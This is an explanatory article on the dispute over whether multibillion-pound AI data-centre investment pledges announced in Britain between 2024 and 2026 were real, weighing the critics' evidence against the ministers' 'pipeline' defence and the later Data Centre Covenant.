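# The dispute over "phantom" AI investment in Britain

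## What was announced, and by whom

The dispute over "phantom" AI investment in Britain concerns announcements made between May 2024 and January 2026, in which technology companies said they would spend billions of pounds on data centres in the country. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and Keir Starmer's Labour government both cited these sums as evidence that their economic policy was working. Critics say a good part of the total is phantom investment, meaning announced sums without matching new money, buildings or jobs in Britain. Nearly all the sums are pledges, which are public statements by a company that it intends to invest a certain amount, whether or not a contract binds it to do so.

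### Data centres, chips and neoclouds

A data centre is a building that houses, powers and cools large numbers of computers. Ordinary ones store files, run websites and process payments. As the entrepreneur Matt Clifford describes in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), AI data centres also train AI models and run the finished models to answer queries and complete tasks (called inference). Both consist mainly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. The chip that does this best is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which engineers first developed for video games and which performs thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres.

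GPUs use a lot of electricity, so the industry measures data centres by power, in megawatts (MW), rather than by floor space. Nscale (2025), a London company, planned 50MW and an initial 23,040 GPUs for its site at Loughton in Essex. That is a little over two kilowatts per chip, roughly what an electric kettle would use if it ran continuously. A site this size needs a grid connection, which is an agreement to supply it with a stated amount of power from the electricity network, and projects have to queue for one.

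The chips are also the largest expense. The building is essentially a warehouse with heavy electrical and cooling plant, and it may stand for decades. The GPUs inside cost tens of thousands of pounds each and lose much of their value within a few years, as faster ones appear. In September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) put its partners' British plans at up to £11bn for up to 120,000 GPUs, or about £92,000 per GPU. This figure suggests that the size of an "investment" closely follows the number of chips, though it is not the price of a chip, because NVIDIA did not itemise the sum. Much of the money leaves the country because the GPUs are made abroad, although the British firm Arm contributes some of the design.

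A neocloud is a company that buys GPUs in bulk, installs them in its own building or in leased space, and rents out their computing power under contract. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out computing power, but as one business among several. Neoclouds typically finance their growth by borrowing against contracts with large customers, so a neocloud's pledge to invest may depend on customers and lenders it has yet to find.

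Two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nscale, recur in the British announcements. CoreWeave was founded in 2017 and is based in New Jersey. Nscale became a UK company only on 29 May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*, it appears to have come out of Arkon Energy, which ran data centres for cryptocurrency mining. Four of Nscale's seven directors lived in the United States, and most of the data centre capacity it had built was in Norway. When the British government called it "one of the UK's leading AI companies" in January 2025, Nscale was less than eight months old and had not yet had to file accounts. It had raised $155m the month before, about a sixteenth of the $2.5bn it was pledging to spend.

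Nvidia sells GPUs to CoreWeave and Nscale and owns shares in both. It has held shares in CoreWeave since 2023. The companies announced their British plans on 16 September 2025, and nine days later Nvidia was among the investors in a $1.1bn funding round for Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Such arrangements are common in the industry, but they mean that some of the money a neocloud spends on Nvidia's chips may have come from Nvidia, and that when Nvidia announces an investment by its partners, it is also partly forecasting its own sales.

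### The announcements

CoreWeave (2024), Nscale (2025) and Microsoft each published the terms of their own pledges. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) sets out the terms of Stargate UK, a project to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain. The UK government's *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities* sets out the terms for the Lanarkshire site. The table lists only what was promised at the time.

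| Date and government | Company | Sum | Promised result | Promised date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2024 (Sunak) | CoreWeave | £1bn | Two data centres; a European headquarters in London | Both data centres in 2024 |
| 13 January 2025 (Starmer) | Nscale | $2.5bn (about £2bn) | Several data centres, the first at Loughton: 50MW, expandable to 90MW; 500 construction jobs and 250 to run the site | Spending over three years; Loughton live in the last quarter of 2026 |
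| 16 September 2025 (Starmer) | OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale (Stargate UK) | None stated by OpenAI | Up to 8,000 GPUs, possibly 31,000 later, at several sites including Cobalt Park in the North East | First GPUs in the first quarter of 2026 |
| 16 September 2025 (Starmer) | Microsoft | $30bn (£22bn) | Cloud and AI infrastructure, plus running costs; with Nscale, the country's largest supercomputer, at Loughton | Spending from 2025 through 2028; Loughton's GPUs in the first quarter of 2027 |
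| 29 January 2026 (Starmer) | DataVita and CoreWeave (Lanarkshire) | £8.2bn | 3,400 jobs; more than 500MW of on-site power | Power within four years; jobs "over the coming years" |

Some of these promises were worded much more firmly than others. CoreWeave's first pledge named a number of data centres and a year, and the company brought two sites into operation, in Crawley and London Docklands, according to digiworld.news' *CoreWeave opens two initial data centres*. The jobs were few, with a planned staff of about 30 at the London headquarters, according to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave to open two UK data centers as part of £1B investment* (2024). CoreWeave pledged a further £750m in October 2024 and £1.5bn more in September 2025, after which the government put its total at £2.5bn, the sum of the first and third pledges. It is unclear how the government treated the £750m.

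The UK government and Nscale described the Loughton project differently from the start. In a press release of 13 January, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the government said that Nscale had signed a contract to build the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre there by 2026. ("Sovereign" here means that the computing power sits in Britain and under British law.) Nscale's statement of the same day referred to the purchase of a site. In September Nvidia said that it and its partners, including Microsoft and Nscale, would build and operate their British sites by the end of 2026, but Nscale dated the delivery of Loughton's GPUs to early 2027. A year later Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, reported that the project could not get enough power from the grid.

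The largest announcements by far came in September, timed for President Trump's state visit. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* put their combined value at £31bn, on top of £44bn that AI and technology companies had already committed under Labour. Microsoft accounted for £22bn of the new money. Only half of Microsoft's sum was capital spending; the other half was for "ongoing operations", which include the 6,000 people it already employed in Britain.

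Stargate UK was a looser commitment. OpenAI undertook to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs, with the possibility of 31,000 over time. Offtake is an agreement to buy what a facility produces, in this case computing power, and a promise to explore one obliges the buyer to very little. Nscale's headline figure for Britain was up to 58,640 GPUs, which is exactly the sum of 23,040 for Loughton, 4,600 for a venture with Nvidia's cloud service and the full 31,000 for OpenAI. More than half of that total therefore depended on purchases that OpenAI had only agreed to consider.

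The Lanarkshire announcement included qualifications, most of them in the notes at the end of the press release. DataVita, the Scottish company developing the site, had supplied the investment and job figures as part of its proposal. About 800 of the 3,400 jobs would be in AI work or running the data centres, and the rest in construction. The £1.5bn from CoreWeave was money it had already announced in September.

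### Why both parties wanted them

Sunak and Starmer made much the same case. Sunak welcomed CoreWeave's pledge as a sign of Britain's position as an "AI and tech superpower" and added that "it's clear our plan is working". Twelve days later he called a general election. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said the money would bring "two new data centres to our shores". Eight months later, Starmer promised in a foreword to make Britain an "AI superpower". Such pledges appeal to any government short of money and growth because the sum is large, a well-known company vouches for it, and the Treasury pays little or nothing. In Lanarkshire, the UK government put in £5m and announced £8.2bn from private investors.

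Labour went further than the Conservatives in making such pledges part of a strategy. Within days of taking office in July 2024 it commissioned Clifford to write the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which appeared in January 2025 with 50 recommendations. Starmer agreed to take all of them forward (the formal response records only partial agreement on some). Clifford's argument starts from computing power, or "compute", which he treats as a strategic asset comparable to skills and data. Britain should draw on three sources of it:

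- publicly owned or allocated machines, for research and critical services;
- privately owned data centres on British soil;
- access to machines abroad, through agreements with allies.

Clifford expected the public share to be the smallest. He wrote that Britain is "a medium-sized country with a tight fiscal situation", so private and foreign capital would have to fund most of the building. If companies are to pay for the infrastructure, and a data centre takes years to build, their pledges are almost the only progress ministers can show in the meantime.

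AI Growth Zones were the plan's main means of attracting that capital. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) defines them as areas with better access to power and support for planning approvals. The first was to be Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, where the government would look for a private partner to build 100MW of capacity and later perhaps 500MW. For later zones, ministers favoured former industrial areas with spare power and willing councils. By January 2026 there were five: Culham, two in Wales, one in the North East of England and one in Lanarkshire. The government linked them to at least £28.2bn of private investment and up to 15,000 jobs. Zone status is a promise of state help and does not by itself bring in this money. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which announced the Lanarkshire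 zone, made that help conditional on the site meeting agreed milestones.

The plan also addressed a worry about dependence on foreign companies. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with its own national champions, but the companies able to spend the most were American. Nscale had its headquarters in London, so it mattered more to ministers than its size would suggest. In City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that having a British-headquartered neocloud was "a really important thing" because Britain had emerged from the previous wave of technology with too few infrastructure companies of its own.

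The government's main promise was growth. In its January 2025 press release, it said the plan "mainlines AI into the veins of this enterprising nation" and cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. The government equated this to gains averaging up to £47bn a year over a decade. Both figures are upper limits that assume Britain fully adopts AI. They are also estimates of the gains from using AI, which does not require data centres in Britain, since a hospital or an accountancy firm can use a model that runs in Norway. Clifford wrote that Britain does not have to own or operate all the compute it will need. He argued for building data centres in Britain mainly on the grounds of economic security and the businesses that might grow up around them, and he did not put a figure on these benefits.

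The government has remained enthusiastic despite the criticism. In November 2026, Chen reported in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* that the growth minister still regarded data centres as "essential infrastructure".

On 9 March 2026 the Guardian reported that several of the multibillion-pound investments were unbuilt, unaudited or consisted largely of imported chips. Narayan replied in his City AM interview the next day that the figures covered a pipeline of projects at different stages of development, and that "no one is saying" the full sum was already in operation.

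## The case that the investments are phantom

For the Guardian investigation published on 9 March, Aisha Down and colleagues checked ministers' announcements. In February 2026 they visited the Loughton site, which was still in use as a scaffolding yard. They searched planning and land records, read company accounts, and sent written questions to DSIT and to the companies.

These methods are good at showing that a building does not exist. Planning records show whether a developer has permission to build, land records show who owns the site, and a visit shows whether work has started. They are much weaker at tracking money, because a company can order chips or arrange a loan without leaving a trace in any of these sources. Company accounts should fill that gap, but they arrive late. Nscale filed its 2024 accounts on 9 March 2026, the day the Guardian published, according to *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS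 LIMITED*, its entry on the Companies House register. Endole, a company-data service, gave the deadline as 31 December 2025. Even if Nscale had filed on time, the reporters would have learned little about the $2.5bn pledge, because the accounts stop at the end of 2024 and Nscale made the pledge two weeks later.

The reporters also looked at a handful of prominent projects, not a random sample. Their findings can show that particular announcements were wrong, or at least premature, but not what share of the national total is phantom.

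At its strongest, the critics' case needs no fraud. It holds that ministers took statements of what companies hoped to do and presented them to the public as things that had happened. DSIT's reply to the Guardian, which Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) quotes, is an example: the AI sector "has attracted more than £100bn in private investment" since Labour took office, and this "is delivering the jobs and opportunities hardworking people deserve". A reader would naturally take that to mean money received and people at work. The critics make four separate charges against claims of this kind, and each needs its own evidence:

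- **The money is not new money for Britain.** Proof would have to come from company budgets and contracts, with dates, and from some estimate of what the company would have spent anyway.
- **The buildings are not new.** Site visits, leases and planning files can settle this.
- **The jobs are not accounted for.** This calls for a count of employees at each site, with existing staff and temporary builders listed separately.
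- **Nobody has checked the sums.** Only the government can say what it checked, so its own answer is the best evidence.

### New money

Jonathan Portes, an economist at King's College London, made the most careful version of the argument about money in a Guardian article in March 2026. He argued that governments combine spending that companies had already planned with spending they might undertake in future, then present the total as one figure and credit it to policy.

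Counting existing plans and counting possible future spending are two different mistakes. The existing plans would have gone ahead under any government, so they don't show whether policy worked. The possible future spending may never happen. Suppose a company was going to spend £6bn in Britain anyway, decides to spend another £1bn because an AI Growth Zone offers it power sooner, and might add £3bn if demand holds up. A minister can announce £10bn without misquoting anyone, but the policy has so far produced £1bn.

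Portes's argument therefore goes beyond the Guardian's site visits, which cannot show whether a project depended on government help. A data centre that opens on schedule might have been built anyway, and an empty field may be the early stage of a project that would not exist without that help.

The announcements themselves are direct evidence that some headline sums included money that was not new on the day. The CoreWeave money was counted again for Lanarkshire, and Microsoft's total included running costs. The larger claim, that companies would have spent much the same without the government's efforts, remains an inference because the companies have not published the internal budgets that would settle it.

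National statistics also give the critics some support. Stan (2026), in *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site*, reports that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) put investment in digital infrastructure at £11.2bn in 2025, 4% less than the year before, using a new measure that gives figures about three times as high as the old one. DSIT's £100bn, spread over the twenty months from July 2024, comes to about £60bn a year, more than five times the ONS figure. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because DSIT counted investment in the whole AI sector, and the largest pledges, made in September 2025, were for spending over several years. One would expect a fall in 2025 if the pledges were phantom, but also if they were genuine and slow to be spent.

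### Buildings, jobs and checks

The charge about buildings has the strongest physical evidence. Michelle Donelan had promised new data centres, but CoreWeave put its machines into rented space in existing ones. At Loughton there was no data centre at all. The two cases are rather different, because although the critics are right that the data centres CoreWeave used were not new, its computers are real and running.

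Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, widened the comparison from a few sites to the whole country. She compiled a dataset for Watershed Investigations, a journalism organisation, from trade directories, industry databases, government data and company websites. It lists 154 operating data centres with a combined capacity of about 2GW, against nearly 20GW planned or announced. Only 5.3GW of the planned capacity belongs to companies already active in the data centre business. The rest, nearly three-quarters, comes from estate agents and infrastructure companies, and some property developers behind such plans have yet to find a buyer or tenant.

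The planned sites are also much larger than Britain's existing ones, of which 93 are under 10MW and only one, near Cardiff, is over 100MW. Sites over 100MW make up 73% of the capacity planned by established operators, so Britain would have to build many sites of a size it has completed only once.

Alexander's figures make it likely that much of the 20GW will never be built. They do not show that ministers' investment totals are phantom, because she counted every data centre project she could find, including many that no minister has claimed credit for. A growing industry will always have more projects planned than operating, and most of the established operators' projects have timetables running to 2030. Her complaint that the government bases policy on unpublished data about these facilities is narrower and easier to verify.

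Jobs are harder to assess. The promised numbers are large, but most of the jobs lie in the future and the figures usually come from the developers. Most of the Lanarkshire jobs are in construction and will end when the site is finished. Critics are correct that nobody has accounted for the jobs, since no count by site has been published. The stronger claim, that the jobs do not exist, is easy to support at Loughton, because a scaffolding yard cannot have been employing 500 people to build a data centre. Elsewhere, that claim rests on the lack of figures, which could also mean that hiring has not begun.

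The critics can cite the government's own statements. DSIT told the Guardian that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". It also acknowledged that there was no contract for Nscale's $2.5bn, although the department's press release had said there was. A department has good reason to avoid such admissions, so they are stronger evidence than what an outsider could infer from a planning file.

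Some critics then asked for more than this evidence supports. Patrick Sullivan, chief executive of the think tank Parliament Street, called in Capacity for a public inquiry into "how this money was allocated" and said that without more data one could only regard it as wasteful spending. But whatever money existed was mostly the companies' own, so ministers could not have wasted it. The public has contributed much less, in the form of staff time, help with power and planning, and grants such as the £5m for Lanarkshire. Raj Abrol, who runs the AI company Galytix, made the more defensible demand that the government track these projects and hold companies to account, especially where public money is at stake.

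### Why a company would overstate

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London who uses the term "phantom investments", argues that large technology companies inflate the impact of their data centres to please governments. She says governments accept the figures because they badly need something to show for their time in office.

The argument is persuasive mainly because the minister and the company both benefit on the day of the announcement. The minister gets a large figure and a photograph with a famous company, and the company gets goodwill from the people who decide on its planning applications, power supply and regulation. If the project later shrinks, the disappointment comes years afterwards, when there may be a different minister. Until then, neither has much reason to check the figure, and a local council or rival developer seldom has the information to dispute it.

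Alexander reports that under a draft national policy the government published with its 2026 Budget, ministers would decide applications for data centres of more than 100MW instead of local councils, with a presumption in favour of consent. A developer with an 80MW scheme would then have a motive to describe it as the first phase of something bigger. The draft came too late to have influenced the pledges of 2024 and 2025, but it could build the incentive that Rikap describes into the planning system.

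Her account is still an inference from motive. No one has published a document in which a company raises a figure to suit a minister, and many of the same facts could be explained more simply by optimistic developers underestimating how long it takes to get power. The nearest thing to evidence of misrepresentation came in July 2026, when a further Guardian investigation found that the Lanarkshire development had misrepresented its plans for supplying the site with power, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026). Even that would show only that a developer overstated its prospects, not that it did so to please the government.

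### Who gains

The critics also ask who profits from an announcement if nothing gets built, and their main example is Nscale. They argue that when a young company makes a large pledge, praise from ministers helps it win customers and raise capital, and its shares rise in value. By this argument, its shareholders become rich, at least on paper, whether or not the data centre ever opens.

Computer Weekly reported that ministers mentioned Nscale only in passing in speeches early in 2025, but that DSIT's press releases later quoted its chief executive, Josh Payne. On 16 September two government releases called it a "British firm". Computer Weekly found the government's high regard for such a young company "curious to say the least".

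In October 2025 Nscale allocated shares at 1p each. On 9 March 2026 it announced a funding round that valued the company at $14.6bn. Critics estimate that the October shares had gained 350,000% in those five months, which would make each one worth about £35.

Companies House filings confirm that Nscale issued many shares at that time. The register records a company's nominal capital, which is the number of shares multiplied by a small face value that need not reflect their market price. Nscale's nominal capital more than quadrupled, from $29,942.94 on 5 September 2025 to $136,864.02 after an allotment on 8 October. Shareholders had meanwhile created a new class of shares and removed their pre-emption rights, which entitled them to be offered new shares first.

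The percentage deserves little weight. Any gain measured from a starting price of 1p will be enormous, and founders of successful start-ups routinely hold shares that cost them next to nothing. At £35 a share, a valuation of $14.6bn implies about 310 million shares. If instead each share had a face value of one US cent, the nominal capital after the October allotment would correspond to fewer than 14 million shares, worth roughly $1,000 each, and the gain would be about ten million per cent. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Nscale has since split every share into 60, so a price per share from after May 2026 cannot be compared directly with one from before.

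It matters more who received the shares, and on what terms. If Nscale issued them to all existing owners in proportion to their holdings, nobody gained anything, because each still owned the same fraction of the company. If it issued them to a chosen few, those people gained at the other owners' expense. The allotment came two weeks after the $1.1bn funding round, on the same day that Øyvind Eriksen, the chief executive of Aker, the Norwegian company that led the round, joined Nscale's board. Some of the new shares may therefore have gone to investors who paid full price. The total on the register does not show which of these happened, so the accusation that insiders made a fortune from the October allotment is at present an inference.

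The evidence about later rewards is firmer. In September 2026 Nscale published a prospectus for a listing on the New York Stock Exchange. *Nscale founder Josh Payne in line for $350m payout after US float* (Young, 2026) reports that the prospectus included a share award for Payne worth up to $350m, or about 2.5% of the company. Those two figures roughly match at the March valuation, but at the $35bn Nscale was hoping for, 2.5% would be worth about $875m. Payne would receive the shares in stages between 2028 and 2032, with 40% depending on the share price, 40% on how much computing capacity Nscale deploys and the rest on other targets. A good part of the award therefore requires Nscale to build or rent computing capacity, which weakens the suggestion that Payne could be paid for announcements alone.

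Nvidia also stands to gain, as both supplier and shareholder. It has invested more than $2bn in Nscale, including $1bn in notes that convert into shares. Nvidia already had a large stake in Nscale when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called it a "national champion for the UK".

Nscale probably owed little of its $14.6bn valuation to its British pledges. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* attributed much of the valuation to a development pipeline of more than 1.3GW, of which Loughton's initial 50MW would be under 4%. The largest contract in the prospectus is for a site in West Virginia. Official support may have mattered more to investors in early 2025, when Nscale had little else to show them, but nobody has measured its effect.

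The critics describe the British pledges as large sums that depend on things that do not yet exist, and that description would also fit much of Nscale's wider order book. Young reports that at the end of August 2026 the company had 55MW in operation, 48MW of it rented from other companies, and $101bn of contracts that had yet to start. Rijo adds that no lender or investor had committed the money to build the West Virginia project.

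Events in autumn 2026 partly supported the claim that shareholders can gain without Loughton. In October, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that Microsoft had withdrawn from the project. That same month, investors were pressing Nscale to accept a valuation of $16bn to $19bn, according to a report collected in Stock Analysis' *Nscale Stock*. This was well below the company's target but still above the March figure. By November, Nscale was considering whether to delay its listing until 2027, which would leave shareholders waiting for a public market in which to sell.

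## The case that the figures describe a pipeline

Ministers reply that the critics have judged building projects as though they should already be finished. Narayan, who became AI minister in September 2025, called the figures a pipeline in his interview with City AM. A developer has to line up a project, hire people, dig and build before switching on the computers. He said that nobody had claimed Britain was "operating sixty-eight billion or whatever of data centres today", and that some of the pipeline was already visible, with live data centres in Lanarkshire and "spades in the ground in parts of the Northeast".

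An empty site in March 2026 was weak evidence against most of the pledges because so little time had passed. When the Guardian published, the Lanarkshire zone was less than six weeks old, the September pledges were less than six months old, and Microsoft had said its spending would run through 2028. A developer needs land, planning permission, a grid connection and finance before it can start building, and until it has them, its site looks the same as one that will never be developed.

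A lack of construction was stronger evidence against a project when its promised opening was close, because the time needed to build no longer explained it. Nscale had said that Loughton would be live in the last quarter of 2026, so the site should not still have been a scaffolding yard in February.

The visible work also shows less than Narayan suggested. Data centres take years to build, so one running in Lanarkshire in March cannot have resulted from the government's announcement at the end of January. The site does show that companies can run data centres there, but not that anyone had begun to spend the £8.2bn.

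DSIT also rejected the Guardian's findings, but its defence fits poorly with the minister's. The department had presented its £100bn as already delivering jobs, whereas a pipeline consists largely of money that companies have yet to spend. On the day of the interview, a parliamentary question was tabled on what proportion of the private investment announced since 2024 was contractually committed. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered on 30 March that the £100bn was the total that firms "have pledged to invest". His answer was more accurate than the department's original reply, but it did not give the proportion that companies are obliged to spend.

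### Why ministers want the computing power

Narayan made the longer case for the policy to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he argued that Britain was badly short of computing power. The United States had 75% of the world's data centre capacity, he said, and Britain "barely features on the table". He said that without domestic computing power, Britain could not build home-grown companies to serve the NHS, national security or industry. He also argued that Britain's productivity was weak partly because it had invested less than the United States in computing and communications equipment.

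Britain cannot make Nvidia's chips and will not be able to for years, so Narayan proposed what he called a "ladder of strategic leverage". Britain would first buy enough chips to run the systems it needs. It would then buy from several suppliers, so that no single one could dictate terms. Narayan said he had been courting Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, three American rivals of Nvidia, as well as British chip companies. Finally, Britain would make its own products in a few areas where it is already strong, such as inference chips and AI models for discovering drugs and materials. He said he did not want Britain to still be filling its data centres with foreign chips in three to five years.

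This argument implies a different test of success from the critics' test of new money, buildings and jobs. If Narayan is right, a data centre with few staff, American owners and imported chips can still be worth having, much as a port with few workers is worth having because other businesses depend on it.

Narayan overstated how much British AI start-ups depend on domestic computing power. In *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, Narayan (2026) told entrepreneurs in February that these start-ups raised almost $8bn in 2025. By his own account, Britain had hardly any computing power at the time, so they must have managed with the little there was or rented machines abroad. Clifford's plan had treated access to machines abroad as a legitimate source of compute. The argument for domestic computing power is more convincing for defence and health records, which a government may want to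 keep in the country.

It is also uncertain whether more chips would give Britain bargaining power. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, pointed out that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced AI models in the preceding weeks. More GPUs in Essex would not have prevented this, because a data centre cannot run a model that the American developer cannot or will not supply. British models and chips might help, but they are at the top of Narayan's ladder, and the pledges mostly concern the bottom.

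Narayan seems to have counted planned chips as actual ones. He told the committee that one of his first acts as minister was to negotiate for 100,000 GPUs, which he called the largest deployment in Europe. He did not name the deal, but Nvidia and its partners had announced plans for up to 120,000 GPUs in Britain in the month he took the job. If he meant those, the total included up to 31,000 GPUs that OpenAI had agreed only to consider taking from Nscale, one of the partners. By mid-April 2026, OpenAI had paused Stargate UK.

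The committee evidence is a reason to want the data centres, but it does not show that the pledges are sound. It also makes it more important to know which centres companies will actually build.

### What the public was told

The figures can fairly be called a pipeline only if ministers told the public so, and sometimes they did. In January 2025 the government wrote that Vantage Data Centres, an American developer, "plans to invest" more than £12bn. A ministerial statement from November 2025, on the UK Parliament website, said that help for AI Growth Zones had "the potential to unlock up to £100 billion". The notes to the Lanarkshire press release said that the developer had supplied the figures. Anyone who read these documents closely would have understood that most of the money was still to come.

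Elsewhere the wording was much firmer. The same release that said Vantage "plans to invest" said that Nscale had signed a contract for Loughton. In his February speech, four weeks before the City AM interview, Narayan said that "we have secured" more than £68bn of investment in AI infrastructure and research since he took office. Most listeners would take "secured" to mean that the money was certain rather than merely pledged, though a minister might defend the word on the grounds that he had secured a promise.

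Narayan was therefore correct that ministers had not claimed to be running £68bn of data centres. But the Guardian had asked whether the money was real, and had not accused them of making that claim. Narayan had himself invited the doubt by using the word "secured".

Ministers' language remained inconsistent after the interview. Within about ten weeks, they had described jobs in the same growth zones both as being created and as expected, and private money as pledged, unlocked and committed. Eight days after the interview, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told the Commons that the government had launched five zones, "creating 15,000 jobs and unlocking £40 billion of investment", as Westminster Brief records. The following week, Narayan (2026), in *AI Growth Zones*, wrote that the zones "are expected to create" more than 15,000 jobs, with hiring to increase as building work progressed.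 In May, Lloyd (2026), a government whip in the House of Lords, wrote in *AI Growth Zones* that companies had "committed" over £28bn to the zones.

Ministers also spoke differently about investment that arrived and investment that left. After OpenAI paused Stargate UK, DSIT was asked in a parliamentary question how it would prevent further withdrawals. In a written answer of 28 April, *AI Growth Zones* (Narayan, 2026), the minister replied that decisions on investment "are a matter for private companies". That was equally true in February, when he said that "we" had secured the money. Because companies make these decisions, the government can claim only part of the credit when one signs up.

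A day earlier, in another answer headed *AI Growth Zones* (2026), Narayan had declined to say whether Nscale would still invest in the North East zone, because discussions with individual companies were commercially sensitive. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep negotiations private, but the public learns little from a pipeline figure without knowing which projects are still in it and how far each has got. Drug companies usually list the candidates in their pipelines by stage of trial, because most of the early ones fail. Narayan acknowledged to City AM that the British projects were at different stages, yet ministers kept quoting them as one sum.

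### What a failed project costs the public

The government's other defence is that the risk is private. Narayan told the committee that almost none of the financing for the growth zones was public, and that the state had supported more than £28bn of private investment mainly by speeding up planning and permits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*, Narayan (2025) had put the public contribution at £5m per zone, for skills and local AI adoption. For five zones, that is £25m, less than 0.1% of the private investment.

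The other direct costs are also small. The law firm CMS's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* describes a proposed £4.5m national team of planning experts to help councils considering AI data centres. Councils in England may also keep all the business rates, a tax on commercial property, from growth-zone sites where no earlier arrangement applies. Central government gives up its share, but that share would be small for a site that is never built.

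Discounted electricity works in a similar way. The government offered cheaper power to data centres in places where their demand would help the grid, but a data centre that never opens uses no power and so receives no discount. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, has argued that the zones are a huge benefit to American companies, which get cut-price electricity. When Byrne put this argument to Narayan, Narayan replied that Britain needed the computing power and did not address the price. Kidron's objection concerns who gains from a finished data centre, so it would stand even if companies kept every pledge.

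A failed project does the most harm by tying up grid capacity. Until someone builds new lines and substations, the network can supply only so much power at a given place, so reserving 500MW for one project may leave the next applicant waiting. The November 2025 measures gave growth zones priority. If a priority project then fails, it will have delayed whoever was behind it in the queue, perhaps a factory or a rival data centre with customers ready to move in. That harm does not appear in the public accounts, because the government has spent nothing.

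The government knew that this could happen. PublicTechnology (2025) reported that the November 2025 Budget referred to "speculative demand in the grid-connection queue" and asked DSIT for a plan to take forward only "the most strategic and credible projects". The Treasury did not name the speculative schemes, and they may have been unrelated to ministers' announcements. Still, it accepted that an announced data centre might not be credible at a time when Narayan was adding such projects to a national total.

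The London Assembly's planning committee warned that the electricity demand of new data centres could delay housing, Greenberg reported on the technology site Digit. A data centre that is never built could cause the same delay by holding an unused grid connection, without giving London a data centre in return. The damage depends largely on how quickly the network operator can take the connection back. It is modest if that takes a year, but if a developer can hold the connection for five years while looking for a tenant, other projects may give up or go elsewhere.

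Land and staff time raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The November measures included protecting land for growth zones, which may prevent other developers from using it. Narayan told the committee that mayors, councils and universities had drawn up the bids, so these bodies have already spent time that could have gone to other work.

Finally, it is risky to base policy on promised investment, and Narayan's two arguments about that risk conflict. He called computing power "foundational" to British sovereignty, but also argued that failed projects would cost the public almost nothing. If computing power is that important, a cancelled project sets back the whole strategy, however little public money was in it. The government has kept some protection against failure, since Narayan said in February that it was putting more than £1bn into public computing for researchers and start-ups.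 Nobody has shown that ministers did less of this because they were counting on the private pledges, but those pledges are so much larger that the temptation is plain.

### The policy under Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 21 July 2026, less than two weeks after the committee hearing. DSIT had announced the figures, and Narayan was the minister who had defended them. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham abolished DSIT, moved most of its work into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and promoted Narayan by inviting him to attend cabinet. Kendall left her post.

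A less enthusiastic AI policy had seemed possible. At the July hearing Byrne cited a Financial Times report that Burnham's team was worried about an AI policy centred on the United States and marked by "unfettered tech boosterism". The government kept the aim of building more data centres but attached more conditions to it. In late September Narayan was still calling for faster construction, but he also wanted to avoid building too much and to give local communities a say, according to the Chinese financial news service Gelonghui's *英国人工智能大臣：必须加快数据中心建设* (2026). On 1 October PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that he was seeking a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called public safety his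 "non-negotiable priority" and promised that working people would not be left to bear the cost of the change.

The main policy change was HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which came with the Budget on 28 October. It sets tests on electricity bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. The Treasury encourages all data centres to meet them but requires only "strategic" ones to do so, in return for extra government help. Alexander (2026) reports in *'Completely lacking in teeth'* that this help includes reserved grid connections and a "ministerial control centre" to speed up power and planning. The title quotes Kat Jones of the campaign group Action to Protect Rural Scotland, who thinks the covenant sacrifices Britain's climate commitments.

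Under the energy test, the Treasury expects developers to make "credible commitments for the grid capacity they request". This in effect accepts that a statement of intent is not enough to justify reserving power. However, the test does not define "credible". A speculative developer would struggle to provide a large deposit or a signed customer, but could easily provide a letter from its chief executive.

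Other ministers have since defended the policy in similar terms. The growth minister, Dan Tomlinson, said Britain would need more data centres but would not accept growth "at any cost" (International Business Times, *UK Minister Backs Data Center Expansion Despite Growing International Backlash*, 2026). The chancellor, John Healey, wanted to keep NHS health data and national security AI in Britain (Jarvis, *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*, 2026). Healey's reason is narrower and easier to defend than Narayan's claim about home-grown companies.

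The covenant also states the government's goal in units of power, estimating that Britain will need 6GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. This target is easier to check than a sum of money, because a developer cannot reach it by counting running costs or announcing the same investment twice. It is also very ambitious. Watershed Investigations' dataset put all of Britain's operating data centres, for AI and other uses, at about 2GW, and the plans of established operators at 5.3GW. Even if those operators finished everything on time and used it all for AI, the remaining 0.7GW would have to come from existing data centres or from developers who have never run one.

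## What the headline totals count

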